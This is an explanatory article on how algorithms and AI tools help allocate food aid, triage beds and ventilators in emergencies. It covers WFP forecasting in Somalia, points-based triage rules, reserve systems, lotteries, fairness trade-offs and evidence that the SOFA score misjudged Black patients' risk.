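# AI systems that allocate food, medicine and aid in emergencies: rules, disclosure, human override and the risk of discrimination

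## What does it mean for an algorithm to allocate resources in a crisis?

Emergencies tend to leave people with less food, medicine, transport or rescue capacity than they need, so someone has to decide who gets it. An algorithm helps make that decision when a stated procedure, now often software, uses facts about people or places to rank them by priority. The procedure can be a simple table of points on a hospital form, a statistical model fitted to data from years of past crises, or a language model like those behind chatbots. Aid agencies, hospitals and emergency call centres use AI systems for parts of this work, mostly to inform a person who makes the final decision.

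### Food aid in Somalia

In 2026 the World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations' food aid agency, used AI analysis in Somalia to position food before conditions got worse. According to the May country brief from WFP (2026), 6 million Somalis faced "crisis" levels of hunger or worse, including about 2 million in the "emergency" phase, one step short of famine. Both terms come from the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a five-phase scale from minimal food insecurity to famine.

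HungerMap Live is a public platform that the World Food Programme (WFP) relaunched in April 2026 with predictive models that Google helped provide. It combines the work of more than 300 WFP analysts with official statistics and data on climate, markets and farming, and it offers AI-assisted forecasts of food needs in 16 countries. It shows where hunger is bad and where it will probably get worse, but it does not choose which villages or households receive aid.

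WFP staff in Somalia choose which communities come first, and whether a community gets cash or specialised help against malnutrition, with help from the forecasts, according to Steinberg (2026), in *In Somalia, AI is helping deliver food to hungry families*. In Burhakaba, a district northwest of Mogadishu, staff used the platform to help identify an urgent need, and WFP gave food to 48,000 people and nutrition support to 3,000 women and children. People also wrote the rule for the wider response, which is to rank districts strictly by severity. It is set out in the aid agencies' joint plan for the year, *Somalia HNRP 2026*, which aims to help 2.4 million of the 4.8 million people in need, in 64 districts, and concentrates on the 21 worst.

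It is hard to tell how much the AI added in Burhakaba, because Steinberg offers no comparison with what staff would have done without the forecasts. Simon Renk, who heads WFP's vulnerability analysis in Somalia, told Steinberg that the agency knew of the danger before children's malnutrition could end in displacement or death. But by May UN agencies had publicly named Burhakaba as a district at risk of famine, and that warning could well have led to the same food being sent there.

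### Five steps, and what can go wrong at each

Any allocation, with or without software, has five steps. Someone chooses an aim, measures people or places, predicts need or benefit, cuts off the list where the supply runs out, and delivers the supplies. HungerMap Live mainly handles the prediction step. Unfairness can enter at any step, and a good forecast does not correct unfairness in the others.

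Who gets aid first depends on the algorithm's aim. Suppose one district has 20,000 people, half of them in the emergency phase, while another has 200,000 people, 15% of them in that phase. Ranking by severity puts the small district first, while ranking by headcount favours the large one, which has 30,000 people in emergency against 10,000. No computer can settle which rule is right, and if one ethnic group makes up the large district, ranking by severity puts that whole group second.

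The next step is measurement. WFP surveys households on how often they ate various kinds of food over the past seven days, and classifies each household's diet as poor, borderline or acceptable. *Forecasting trends in food security with real time data* (2023) tried to predict the regional share of households below "acceptable" 60 days ahead. That share leaves out any settlement that interviewers cannot reach, so if its people are hungrier than their neighbours, the region looks better fed than it is.

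A prediction can itself be biased against a group. In *Regulatory Gap in Health Tech*, Becker describes an algorithm for distributing extra care management that underestimated the needs of Black patients and overestimated those of white patients, which made Black patients less likely to get the extra care.

When supplies ran short in 2025, WFP cut aid in Somalia in three rounds and reduced its coverage from 66 districts to 45, according to its *Somalia Annual Country Report 2025*. A family in a dropped district could lose its food aid while a slightly better-off family across the boundary kept it. The agency also cut payments to 70% of the recommended value and shortened assistance from six months to three. Setting the amount and duration of aid is also an allocation decision, because the same budget can give less to more people or more to fewer.

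Being on the list does not guarantee that a person receives aid. The same report lists interference by "gatekeepers", local figures who control access to camps and settlements, as a risk to both targeting and the collection of aid. Aid workers cannot reach some Somali communities at all, and Jamaica Gleaner's *World News August 20 2026* (2026) described people walking three or four hours to a health facility as a result. People too weak to make the walk miss out, even if they rank high on the list.

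### Points scores, trained models and language models

The simplest system is a fixed points score. A committee decides which factors count and how many points each is worth, and anyone can check the total by hand. One example is the SOFA score of organ dysfunction, which many hospitals built into their pandemic triage rules. Its weights stay the same until people change them, even when a new disease makes them wrong.

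In a trained statistical model, a computer sets the weights by fitting them to past cases. Machefer, Ronco and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning*, assembled monthly data on areas within 80 countries from 2007 to 2024 and forecast which areas would be in IPC phase 3 ("crisis") or worse three, six and nine months later. Their models did better than assuming that an area stays in its last known phase, but results varied a great deal by country. On a scale where 1 means that the warnings identify crises perfectly, scores were close to 1 for Yemen and South Sudan but only 0.429 for Nigeria, despite more than 11,000 test observations. Part of the gap arises because even random guesses score higher on this measure where crises are common, but a planner in a country with few crises still has less reliable warnings.

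The "crisis" that these models predict is itself a human judgement. IPC analysts weigh the evidence until they reach consensus, and the other classification in the study, from the Famine Early Warning Systems Network, is based on experts' scenarios. A model that predicted these classifications perfectly would also reproduce whatever errors the experts made through their blind spots.

A language model works from the text of a case, such as a triage note or the transcript of a call, and needs no fixed list of inputs. It can use facts that a form would leave out, but it can also respond to facts that should not matter. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when researchers gave such models real emergency records in 221,556 simulated choices, one stigmatising detail moved some high-risk patients down the queue.

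### What the human does

The phrase "human in the loop" covers at least three jobs. A person may approve each decision before it takes effect, like a nurse who sees a suggested priority and then assigns one. A person may step in only on exceptions, while the software handles routine cases. Or a person may audit decisions afterwards, checking a sample from the last month for patterns.

The mistakes a person can catch depend on their job. A nurse can notice that the tool has badly misjudged the patient in front of her, but she is unlikely to notice that it ranks one neighbourhood slightly too low across a thousand patients. An auditor can find that pattern, but a month too late to help those patients. Someone who handles exceptions sees only the cases selected for review, so a case that the software gets wrong with high confidence may never reach a human.

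Having a "human in the loop" can even mean that a person does nearly everything. WFP and the German Aerospace Centre are preparing an amphibious aid truck for dangerous terrain. *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (2026), an AFP story published by Geo News, reports that the project coordinator insisted on a human in the loop. In this case, the human steers the truck by remote control.

### Counting the mistakes

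Suppose 20 of a village's 100 households are hungry, and the village has enough food for 10 households. An algorithm selects 10, of which 8 are hungry. *Inclusion error* is the share of recipients who should not have received food, here 2 out of 10, or 20%. *Exclusion error* is the share of those who should have received food who did not, here 12 out of 20, or 60%.

Even a flawless ranking would have left out 10 of the 20 hungry households, so 50 of the 60 percentage points of exclusion error come from the shortage and 10 from the algorithm. In Somalia, where WFP reaches one in ten people in need, exclusion error would be 90% even with perfect software. Renk made a similar point to Steinberg, that better evidence for prioritising does not make the shortage acceptable.

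*Calibration* means that people with the same score have the same actual risk, whatever their group. Suppose 100 patients from group A and 100 from group B all have a score that predicts a 30% risk of death. If 30 die in group A and 20 in group B, the score is accurate for A but overstates the risk for B. A rule that favours likely survivors would then give a bed to an A patient scored at 25% over a B patient scored at 30%, even though the B patient's actual risk is lower, at 20%.

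A tool can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) reviewed 27 studies and pooled four that tested AI triage of adults in emergency departments, finding a discrimination score of 0.874. Roughly, this means that the tool gives a randomly chosen patient who became critically ill a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not 87% of the time. Halving every score would not change this figure, because the patients would stay in the same order. The review found that calibration reporting was incomplete and that the models had seen little testing outside the places that built them, so whether the scores mean the same thing for different groups is mostly an open question.

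An *override* is a human decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. If a tool makes 200 recommendations and nurses depart from 12, the override rate is 6%. The rate alone is nearly uninformative, because all 12 overrides could have been correct or all mistaken, and some of the other 188 recommendations may have been ones that should have been overridden.

### What an emergency changes

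When an algorithm wrongly denies a family food in March, sending food in June does not undo the hunger. Insurers and tax offices also rank people by algorithm, but they can often correct a mistake the following month. Appeals and audits work well enough for a refund, but they lose much of their value when the harm is permanent.

Data also go out of date faster in a crisis. In 2025 IPC analysts projected that 921,000 Somalis would be in the emergency phase between October and December. Only months after that projection, a joint monitoring report in December found 1.73 million at risk of falling into it. Agencies also collect less data, partly for lack of money. According to WFP's release on HungerMap Live, the agency's "data footprint" shrank by 25% in a year. The evidence on how trained models handle missing data is fairly encouraging. Machefer and colleagues found that models built to tolerate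 gaps performed about as well as models that needed complete records.

Unfamiliar conditions are harder to forecast. The same study compared what its model relied on with what appeared to cause food crises. Food price levels carried the most weight in the forecasts but had no detectable causal effect three months later. Sudden conflict carried the least weight, although it appeared to be a primary cause. An unusually violent month raised the probability of crisis by 1.7 to 4.9 percentage points, depending on the source of the conflict data. Such a model would probably predict crises well when pressures build slowly, but late when a war breaks out.

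People also have less time to check anything. Renk describes the platform's purpose as shortening the interval between a warning and a decision, which also shortens the time in which somebody might notice that the warning is wrong.

### Where such systems were in use in 2025 and 2026

The clearest uses of algorithms in aid work are forecasts and assessments. Besides HungerMap Live, a UN initiative called Disha analyses anonymised mobile phone data to see where people are fleeing, and satellite images to see which buildings a disaster has damaged. Experts still draw up some of the most consequential lists by hand. For example, a panel from WFP and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization agrees on the two agencies' "hunger hotspots" by consensus, according to *A Troubling Forecast*. The International Rescue Committee has 20 AI projects, according to its *How the IRC is using AI to reach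 more people in crisis*, but the number of projects is a poor guide to how often software affects who gets help. Forecasts also direct little money so far. Schemes that pay out before a crisis received about 1% of international humanitarian assistance in 2025, according to Machefer and colleagues.

Hospitals have gone further by using AI to make recommendations about individual patients. Cheng (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)*, summarises an evaluation of one such tool in real use. Nurses still made the decisions, but with the tool's advice they identified patients who needed critical care more accurately, and patients moved through the department faster. Ashour and El-Banna project from scenario calculations that AI triage might mean 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits, but also 45 to 120 more false alarms,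 each of which takes a place from another patient when the department is full.

Software makes the final decision less often, and it does so in peripheral steps of the process. WFP's identity checks in Somalia may be one example. The agency deactivated more than 3.9 million duplicate identities and now uses biometrics to re-verify recipients of mobile money every six months. These checks match identities and don't forecast need, but a false match could deprive someone of a payment, just as a low ranking could.

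Short-staffed emergency call centres in the United States have also begun to let AI handle non-emergency calls, as Iowa Public Radio's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026) reported, and a regional dispatch centre in Massachusetts announced a phased start in August 2026. The risk is that an urgent call sorted into the non-emergency queue will have to wait. A poll of 740 emergency communications professionals, reported in Carey's *Survey* (2026), found that 42% of 911 centres were "using, piloting or evaluating" AI, a figure that may include centres that have only looked at it. Respondents wanted to begin with transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. In Britain, the National Health Service plans to have AI in its app route patients to services automatically by April 2028, according to Pkhakadze's *NHS Embraces Algorithmic Patient Routing* (2026).

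Any such survey probably misses some systems. Seattle's fire department used AI to analyse medical 911 calls for more than two years without telling the public, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026).

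## How does a written rule decide who comes first?

The people who set the aim of an allocation usually choose from a short list of ethical principles. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, examined eight of them for goods such as organs, vaccines and intensive care beds, and concluded that none is sufficient alone. They also rejected the idea that doctors can avoid the choice by relying on "medical need". Medical facts and AI predictions can establish a patient's chances, but they can't settle whether the patient with better chances should come first.

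### The principles and their problems

Saving the most lives is the easiest principle to defend. If every life counts, saving five people is better than saving one, and nobody has to judge whose life is worth more. But under this principle, only the number of people saved matters. Persad and colleagues find it unclear whether to save one 20-year-old who would live another 60 years or three 70-year-olds who would live another ten each.

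If rescuing a 20-year-old would add 60 years of life and rescuing another patient would add 30, a rule that counts life-years puts the 20-year-old first. If living longer is good, a rescue that adds more years does more good. But the total doesn't show who gets the years. A rule that maximises it would give one more year to an 80-year-old rather than eleven months to someone who would otherwise die at 20.

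Priority to the worst-off can mean two things. In emergency rooms it means treating the sickest first, because they will die without help while the others may recover or get their turn later. Persad and colleagues think this rule fails when the shortage lasts. If an acutely ill patient gets the only liver today, someone with a slower disease goes without, and may be even worse off when their own liver fails.

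On the other reading, the worst-off are those who would die youngest, so the young come first. Critics call this age discrimination. Defenders reply that every 65-year-old was once 25, so priority by age, unlike priority by race or sex, can treat whole lives equally. Applied strictly, the rule puts a two-month-old ahead of a 20-year-old, which Persad and colleagues consider a mistake because the 20-year-old has a developed personality and projects that death would cut short.

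Some doctors defend first come, first served as a natural lottery. It also spares them from taking a ventilator away from one patient to give it to another. But it favours people who hear about supplies early, travel fast and can leave work or children to stand in a queue. Somalis who walk three or four hours to a clinic would do badly under it, however sick they were.

A real lottery avoids that problem. It gives everyone the same chance, needs very little information and is hard to corrupt. But a patient who would gain four months of life is as likely to be chosen as one who would gain 40 years.

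The case for putting essential workers first rests on instrumental value (treating a nurse may save the nurse's future patients) and reciprocity (society owes something to people who took risks on its behalf). Instrumental value is probably a better argument for vaccines than for ventilators, since a nurse sick enough to need a ventilator is unlikely to be back at work before the surge ends. The main objection is that somebody has to decide who is deserving, as a Seattle committee did in the 1960s when it rationed dialysis and favoured parents and church-goers.

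Persad and colleagues recommend a mixed approach they call the complete lives system. It favours people between roughly 15 and 40, considers prognosis and the number of lives saved, uses lotteries to choose between similar patients, and gives priority to essential people only in public health emergencies. They rightly stress that it is a framework and not an algorithm, but they leave out the hardest part, which is setting the weights a computer would need to rank two patients.

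### Need, outcome and gain

A hospital also has to turn a principle into something it can measure. Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, distinguishes the greatest need, the best outcome and the greatest gain. If a ventilator would raise patient A's chance of survival from 5% to 20%, B's from 40% to 85% and C's from 80% to 95%, then A has the greatest need, C would have the best outcome and B would gain the most. B's chance would rise by 45 percentage points, compared with 15 for each of the others, so a planner who wants to save the most lives should choose B.

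Many triage scores measure the risk of death in hospital rather than how much a patient would benefit from treatment. Ranking patients by lowest risk can therefore put someone first who would probably have lived without intensive care. Hospitals can reduce this error by scoring only patients who already need intensive care, which keeps most such people off the list.

Gain is also the hardest of the three to predict. A model needs to estimate what would happen to the same person with and without the ventilator, but past records show only one of those outcomes. Das adds that some kinds of people may rarely have received a service, so there is little data on how much it would help them. He also says that if doctors pass over the sickest patients, other people may come to feel that society could abandon them too, a harm that a survival model leaves out.

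### Adding up points

The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021) is a model policy that combines several principles into a single points score and leaves the decisions to people. Under the policy, hospitals should use the score only when intensive care is full or about to be, and when they have failed to move patients elsewhere in the region. A triage team, separate from the doctors treating the patient, adds up the points, and patients with lower totals come first.

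| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Risk of dying in hospital | 1 if under 25%, 2 if 25–49%, 3 if 50–75%, 4 if over 75% |
| Likely to die within a year from an end-stage illness, even after surviving this one | add 4 |
| Frontline essential worker | subtract 1 |
| Home in a highly disadvantaged neighbourhood | subtract 1 |

If two patients tie and their ages differ significantly, the younger one goes first. If they are of similar age, the team chooses between them at random. Hospital leaders decide at least twice a day which totals are low enough to qualify for a bed.

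The designers left out long-term life expectancy because it would count against people with disabilities and people whom poverty has made ill, so a patient likely to live three more years ranks equally with one likely to live 30. They stopped recommending the SOFA score as the measure of risk, partly because of evidence that it was miscalibrated for Black patients. The neighbourhood deduction offsets some of the disadvantage that poorer patients face because of chronic illness.

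They give much less explanation of how heavily each principle should count against the others. Patients with lower scores come first, and being a bus driver lowers the score by one point, as much as being one risk band lower. A bus driver with a 74% risk of death therefore scores 2, the same as an office worker with a 26% risk. If the driver is 40 and the office worker is 70, the driver gets the ventilator. With a 76% risk, the driver would have scored 3 and lost. Probably no one meant two percentage points to matter so much.

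The four points for a short life expectancy create another trade-off. A patient with a terminal illness and a 10% risk of dying in hospital scores 5, while a patient with no such illness and an 80% risk scores 4. The second patient therefore goes first, with a 20% chance of leaving hospital alive, although the first had a 90% chance of leaving and living for some months. That choice is defensible, but few people would notice it from reading the table.

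In *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments*, Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues (2020) argue that some of these values have no common unit. In an older score that many hospitals adapted, patients aged 12 to 40 get one point and those aged 61 to 74 get three. A SOFA score under 6 also gets one point, and one of 10 to 12 gets three. Other things equal, a 30-year-old with badly failing organs ties with a 65-year-old in much better condition, only because both scales happen to run from one to four.

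Committees have sometimes avoided specifying how much weight a factor should get. In April 2020, Massachusetts published a precise points table but added that workers vital to the public health response should get "heightened priority", without explaining how much. A triage officer could have improvised, but anyone turning the rule into software would have had to invent a number. The state dropped the clause that October.

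The complaint that points hide trade-offs is only partly right, because anyone can work out the rates in the Pittsburgh table, as shown above. A doctor who decides by judgement makes the same trade-offs in a way that nobody can check.

### Setting units aside

If a points system gives a group priority, that priority applies to every ventilator. New York's planners worried in 2015 that if health workers came first, some communities might have no ventilators left for anyone else, including children. They dropped the idea, and a group in Minnesota did the same for similar reasons.

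Pathak and colleagues proposed a reserve system. The hospital divides its units, such as ventilators, into categories, decides how many go in each, and ranks patients separately for each category. It can then favour health workers for some ventilators and ignore occupation for the rest. The division is only for accounting, so no particular machine belongs to a category.

Many patients qualify in more than one category, so the hospital also has to decide which category to fill first. Suppose it has 10 ventilators and 14 patients, numbered from the one a ventilator would help most to the one it would help least. A ventilator would raise patient 1's chance of survival by 80 percentage points, patient 2's by 75, and so on down to 15 for patient 14. Patients 2, 5, 8, 11, 13 and 14 are essential workers. The hospital reserves three ventilators for essential workers and opens the other seven to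 everyone, ranking patients within each category by how much they would gain.

| Procedure | Workers who get a ventilator | Others who get one | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No priority for workers | 2, 5, 8 | 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10 | 5.75 |
| Reserved units first | 2, 5, 8 | 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10 | 5.75 |
| Open units first | 2, 5, 8, 11, 13 | 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 | 5.50 |
| Workers before everyone else | 2, 5, 8, 11, 13, 14 | 1, 3, 4, 6 | 5.15 |

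If the hospital fills the reserved units first, they go to workers 2, 5 and 8, who would have received ventilators anyway, so the reserve changes nothing. If it fills the open units first, patients 1 to 7 take them, including workers 2 and 5, and the three reserved units go to workers 8, 11 and 13. Patients 9 and 10, who would have received ventilators under the first order, get none. A committee might well leave the choice of order to a programmer.

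Filling reserved units first guarantees a group a minimum, while filling them last gives the group a boost on top of what it would get in open competition. *Reserve System Design for Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in a Pandemic* (Pathak, Persad and colleagues, 2022) gives a hypothetical case with 100 beds, 20 of them reserved for essential workers, who make up 80 of the 200 patients. The workers get 40 beds if the reserved beds are filled first and 52 if they are filled last. US states made both choices in their vaccine programmes. Massachusetts planned a 20% reserve for hard-hit areas as a boost, and Connecticut's 25% reserve for vulnerable communities was a guaranteed minimum.

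Pathak and colleagues proved that a group always does at least as well when its category comes later in the order, provided that there are no more than five categories, everyone can receive a unit from any category, each patient has preferential status in at most one, and all categories share the same underlying ranking. With six categories, they found a counterexample in which a group receives three units if its category moves earlier and only two if it stays later. So a planner with a complicated reserve has to simulate it to see how the order affects each group.

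A reserve is easier to audit than a points total, because the hospital can publish the lowest-ranked patient who got a unit in each category. If the hospital allocates the open units first, the cut-offs are patient 7 for open units and patient 13 for reserved ones, and patient 9 can see that the rule was followed. But the size of the reserve is as much a judgement as the size of a points deduction. The theory also assumes a known group of patients and a fixed number of identical units, but patients in a real surge arrive one after another.

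### Leaving part of the choice to chance

A weighted lottery gives everyone some chance and gives better odds to people with stronger claims. If a ventilator would add 60 percentage points to one patient's chance of survival and 40 to another's, the first might get six tickets and the second four.

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) cites research on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness, which holds that people's claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength. A strict ranking violates this near the cut-off. If there are ten ventilators, patient 10 gets one and patient 11 does not, although their claims are almost equally strong. A lottery can at least give them similar chances.

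Uncertainty in the predictions strengthens the case for a lottery. Two models can be equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals, so which of two patients lives may depend on which software the hospital bought. If every hospital in a region uses the same model, a patient it underrates will lose out at all of them, whereas separate lotteries would give that patient several chances.

A lottery may, however, save fewer lives. With the 14 patients above, an equal lottery for all ten ventilators saves 4.75 lives on average, one fewer than ranking by gain. Weighting the lottery helps only a little. In the two-patient case, the weighted lottery saves 0.52 lives on average, compared with 0.50 for a coin toss and 0.60 for always choosing the stronger candidate. *A Model of Supply-Chain Decisions for Resource Sharing* (2020) summarises a study that compared four rationing rules and found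 that taking the least serious cases first was the most efficient, although random selection better balanced efficiency with fairness.

A more limited lottery loses far fewer lives. If patients 1 to 7 get ventilators automatically and the other seven draw lots for the last three, an average of 5.45 lives are saved, a loss of 0.3. If the model's ranking of those seven is no better than chance, the average loss is zero.

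An uncertain prediction is rarely worthless. Someone who cares only about saving the most lives should follow any prediction that is even slightly better than chance, so uncertainty alone doesn't justify a lottery. The case for a lottery also depends on the premise that people with nearly equal claims deserve nearly equal chances, even if that means saving fewer lives. That premise seems reasonable for close calls near the cut-off, where a lottery would save only slightly fewer lives.

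### When to stop putting the worst-off first

Hospitals normally favour the sickest patients, but in a crisis they switch to those who are more likely to survive. In *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026) use a mathematical model, with no patient data, to work out when a planner should switch.

It has two types of patient, vulnerable and strong, and a ventilator multiplies anyone's chance of survival by the same factor. The strong therefore gain more in percentage points. An efficient policy treats them first, and a worst-off-first policy treats the vulnerable first. The planner judges each policy by a mixture of the average chance of survival and the lowest chance that any patient has. In the simplest version, welfare *v* satisfies

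*v* = (1 − *v*) × average + *v* × lowest,

which gives *v* = average / (1 + average − lowest). The better things are overall, the more the worst-off patient counts.

In their illustration, vulnerable patients have a 10% chance of survival, strong patients have a 50% chance, and a ventilator doubles either chance. There are 100 patients and 50 ventilators. If 10 patients are vulnerable, an average of 67 people survive when the vulnerable are treated first, against 71 under the efficient policy, which treats strong patients first. But treating the vulnerable first raises the lowest chance of survival from 10% to 20%, and welfare is higher, at 0.456 against 0.441. If 25 patients are vulnerable, an average of 55 people survive when they are treated first, against 65 under the efficient policy, and welfare is higher under the efficient policy, at 0.419 against 0.407.

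The general result is that the planner should treat vulnerable patients first when their share of all patients is below a threshold, and strong patients first when it is above. The threshold falls as ventilators become scarcer. With 15 vulnerable patients out of 100, priority switches from the vulnerable to the strong when the supply falls to 20 ventilators, which is still enough for every vulnerable patient.

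When there are too few treatments for all 15 vulnerable patients, the efficient policy always ranks first, but the reason is rather artificial. The model includes only the lowest chance of survival, so treating 14 of the 15 does nothing for the worst-off. A planner who cared how many people were badly off might switch later.

The direction of the switch is an assumption. Echenique and colleagues assume that if a society prefers some unequal outcome to an equal one, it still does when everyone's welfare shrinks by the same proportion. They also study the opposite assumption, under which a planner cares more about the worst-off as conditions worsen. Their examples include Indonesia, which directed scholarships to its poorest students during the 1997 financial crisis. The aid plan for Somalia, which ranks strictly by severity, also puts the worst-off first in a severe crisis. Either attitude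 can be mathematically consistent, but people have to choose between them.

### The price of fairness

The *price of fairness* is the best total benefit available without a fairness requirement, divided by the best total with it. In the ventilator example, the price of fairness for filling open units first is 5.75 / 5.50, or about 1.05. A value of 2 would mean that the requirement halves the best total benefit.

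Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, asked how much total benefit can be lost by requiring fairness when a model has better data on one group than another. In an invented case, there are 100 doses of a drug and two groups of 1,000 people, each with 100 people who need it. The model identifies those 100 people perfectly in group A. It has no useful data on group B, so it gives everyone there the same 10% probability of need. Both sets of predictions are calibrated, but a rule that gives doses to the people with the highest probabilities gives all 100 to group A. Every dose reaches someone who needs it, while the 100 people in need in group B get none.

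One remedy is *equal opportunity*, which requires that the same share of people in need get the drug in each group, so that exclusion error is equal. Group A then gets about 9 doses and group B about 91, but nine in ten of group B's doses go to people who don't need them. Only about 18 people in need get the drug, so the price is 5.5. If each group had 10,000 people and still only 100 in need, the price would be about 50, and it has no upper limit. The same holds for *max-min fairness*, which maximises the benefit to whichever group does worse.

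*Proportional fairness* is less strict. With equal-sized groups, it maximises the product of the two groups' benefits. Here it splits the doses evenly and reaches 55 people in need, while the best possible allocation would reach 1.8 times as many. Bachmat and Livni Navon proved that with two equal-sized groups and a perfectly calibrated model, the rule always achieves at least half the best possible total. If the groups differ in size, the guarantee depends on the size of the group whose needs the model predicts better. When that group is a tenth of the population, the rule might achieve only a tenth of the best total.

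They also propose a version of equal opportunity that compares each group's benefit with the most it could get if it were given every dose. If the planner can choose a separate rule for each group, the highest possible total benefit is at most the total under this version multiplied by the number of groups. This version also splits the doses evenly in the example.

These are worst-case limits, and actual losses may be much smaller. Das reports that he and two colleagues found that helping those who gain most often led to a smaller loss than helping the most vulnerable first. He suggests that this may partly explain why societies accept the former kind of triage in short emergencies.

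A fairness rule may also reach far fewer people in need because the data are bad. If a survey raised the model's accuracy in choosing people in group B from 10% to 50%, equal opportunity would reach 67 people in need, more than proportional fairness reached without the survey.

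## Did pandemic triage scores disadvantage some groups?

Some pandemic triage rules would probably have put Black patients in the United States at a disadvantage, though the size of the disadvantage depends on the rule and the hospital. Several large studies found that the SOFA score overstated Black patients' risk of death, so a rule that used it to favour likely survivors would have ranked them too low. Studies of complete triage rules have had mixed results. In Boston, Black patients were nearly twice as likely as other patients to be placed in the lowest priority group, but a study in Miami found no difference by race.

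Nearly all of these results are simulations, because US hospitals planned for rationing far more often than they rationed. Researchers applied triage rules to the records of patients who had received care, to see who would have been turned away. The rules are points tables, not trained AI models, although some hospitals used software to add up the points.

### How the SOFA score works

European intensive care doctors devised the score at a meeting in Versailles in 1994 and published it two years later, according to *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*. The score gives 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems, so the total runs from 0 to 24.

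| Organ system | Main measurement |
|---|---|
| Lungs | How well oxygen passes into the blood |
| Circulation | Blood pressure, and drugs needed to support it |
| Brain | Glasgow Coma Scale, a bedside test of consciousness |
| Liver | Bilirubin in the blood |
| Blood clotting | Platelet count |
| Kidneys | Creatinine in the blood |

*Using the SOFA 2.0 score* points out that the score's designers wanted to describe how badly a patient's organs were failing, not to predict who would die. Triage planners adopted it anyway because patients with higher scores die more often and hospitals already collect the measurements. Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline*, add that an objective score makes decisions more consistent and may spare doctors some distress. More accurate models exist, but they are harder to explain to the public.

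The score can go wrong in how it assigns points for kidney function. It uses creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. A level of 2.0 milligrams per decilitre adds two points and 3.5 adds three, whether the kidney problem is new or years old. According to *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021), Black patients have higher creatinine on average than white patients whose kidneys work equally well. Chronic kidney disease was also more common among Black patients in that study, appearing in 20% of their intensive care stays compared with 12% of white patients' stays.

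### A wrong score and an unjust one

Suppose that each point for a newly failing organ adds four percentage points to a patient's risk of death, and that points for old kidney disease add nothing. (In reality they add something.) Ann and Ben both score 8. All of Ann's points come from her new illness, so her risk is 32%. Two of Ben's come from a kidney condition he has had for years, so his risk is 24%. Carl scores 7, all of it new, and his risk is 28%.

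If one ventilator is left, the rule gives it to Carl, although Ben is more likely to survive. If long-standing kidney disease is more common in Ben's racial group, the rule will make this mistake more often with members of that group, even though it does not include race.

Suppose instead that the score is accurate for everyone, but Ben's group has worse access to doctors and reaches hospital later. Out of every 100 patients, 40 in his group score 8 or more, compared with 20 in Carl's. If there are only enough ventilators for patients who score below 8, the rule turns away patients from Ben's group at twice the rate of Carl's. A better formula can't fix this, because those patients really are less likely to survive.

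The two complaints need different remedies. Correcting a wrong score can both save more lives and treat the disadvantaged group more fairly. When an accurate score reflects earlier injustice, helping the group may mean saving fewer lives, and somebody has to decide whether to accept that trade-off.

### Was the score wrong about Black patients?

Miller and colleagues tested this using records of 111,885 intensive care stays at 118 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Black and white patients had the same median score, 4. But among patients with scores under 6, who get first priority under a widely copied Pennsylvania rule, 2.7% of Black patients died, compared with 3.8% of white patients. Within the same hospital, Black patients in this group had 35% lower odds of death than white patients. A smaller gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, other illnesses and diagnosis.

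The kidney points were partly responsible. Black patients had 9% lower odds of death than white patients with the same kidney score. The clotting points had the opposite bias, since Black patients had 9% higher odds of death than white patients with the same clotting score.

The researchers then found that the cut-offs would have to move by two points for Black and white patients who qualified for care to have the same odds of death. In a severe shortage, where only patients with scores under 6 get a bed, that change would also admit Black patients with scores of 6 or 7. These patients had 2,601 stays, or 15.6% of all Black patients' stays, and Miller and colleagues count them all as inappropriately deprioritised.

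That count is probably too high. Moving the cut-off by two points equalises the *average* risk of everyone who qualifies, but a fair cut-off depends on the risk of patients whose scores are close to it. Subtracting the study's tiers gives death rates of 9.4% for Black patients and 11.1% for white patients with scores of 6 or 7. Among white patients with a score of 8, 16.6% died, so each extra point meant roughly three percentage points more risk. On these raw figures, the score overstated Black patients' risk near the cut-off by about half a point. Comparing patients within the same hospital might make the error somewhat larger.

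Other work from before the pandemic had similar findings. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* tested SOFA and two other scores in two databases, one of which Miller and colleagues had also used. All three scores overestimated deaths in every ethnic group, most notably among Black and Hispanic patients. They were better calibrated for the sickest patients.

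Two overlapping studies examined COVID patients in the Yale New Haven hospital system. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* (Tolchin, Oladele and colleagues, 2021) found that 20% of Black patients had a SOFA score of 6 or more within a day of admission, compared with 14% of white patients. Yet *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* (Roy, Showstark and colleagues, 2021) found that only 11% of Black patients died in hospital, compared with 15% of white patients.

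Part of this apparent racial bias may come from age, which SOFA leaves out. The white patients were much older, with a median age of 75 compared with 62 for Black patients. Once Roy and colleagues accounted for age, score, other illnesses and social factors, Black and white patients had similar odds of death. Even if age explains part of the error, a triage team that ranked patients by SOFA alone would still put Black patients at a disadvantage.

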